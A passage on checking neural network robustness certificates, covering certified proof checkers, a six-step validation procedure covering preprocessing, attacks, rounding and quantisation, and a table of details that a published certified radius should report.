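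The checker also has to be correct. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's checker was part of Marabou itself. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a later version, in the theorem prover Imandra, as the first certified proof checker for neural network verification. *TorchLean* (2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to check external certificates against the same network definition that it executes. Its fast numerical routines are external and unverified, so a checked proof doesn't automatically cover their rounding.

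### A checking procedure

1. Confirm the preprocessing. Run a few stored images through the whole system and compare the scores with the verifier's copy of the network. If the system subtracts 0.5 from each pixel and divides by 0.25, a pixel change of 0.01 becomes 0.04 at the network's input, and reporting 0.04 as the pixel radius would overstate it fourfold. If the certificate covers only pixels between 0 and 1, the system has to clip or reject anything else.

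2. Attack inside the certified region, using the deployed program. A good starting point is the input that minimises the verifier's final linear bound, followed by many random starts. Check that the attacked input really lies inside the region. Ladner and colleagues tightened this rule for the 2026 competition, because a tolerance on the input limits can make a safe problem unsafe. Inputs now have to satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers recompute the output with one fixed version of the software. If the output meets its condition only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof.

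3. Compare the certified radius with the attack radius for every image. The averages can look fine even if the certified radius is larger on one image, and a single such case proves that something is wrong.

4. Test the verifier itself. Run random inputs from the region through the network and check that every hidden value lies within its computed interval. The verifier ACT includes a check of this kind. Then try problems with planted counterexamples, using the same types of layers as the real network.

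5. Repeat the final bound in 64-bit arithmetic, with outward rounding if the tool supports it. A change of sign or a large change in value means that the certificate depends on rounding. Agreement is reassuring but proves nothing without outward rounding.

6. Confirm that the certified network is the deployed one. Compare the weight files, then compare outputs after any conversion or compilation. Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits, needs a new certificate. With 256 levels between $-1$ and 1, each weight can change by about 0.004. Over 784 inputs between 0 and 1, that can shift a neuron's input by about 3. Compilation may leave the weights alone but change the order of additions, so the allowance for rounding has to cover the compiled version.

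### What a published radius should state

Two radii are comparable only if the following details match or the reader can convert between them.

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Norm and input limits | The norm defines the region, and excluding impossible pixel values can enlarge the radius. |
| Input scale | A radius of 0.03 for pixels from −1 to 1 is 0.015 for pixels from 0 to 1. |
| Sample of inputs | With 200 random images and a verified accuracy near 50%, the 95% sampling error is about 7 percentage points either way. |
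| Misclassified inputs | If 20 of 100 images are misclassified and the rest average 0.05, counting the 20 as zero gives 0.04. |
| Time limit | A longer limit can certify more images. The report should say how it counts timeouts and whether the limit includes startup. |
| Hardware and arithmetic | These determine how much a program can compute in the time allowed, and which rounding errors the certificate covers. |
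| Confidence level | A failure probability of 0.001 per image allows up to a 50% chance of at least one false certificate among 500. Keeping the overall chance to 0.001 requires 0.000002 per image. |
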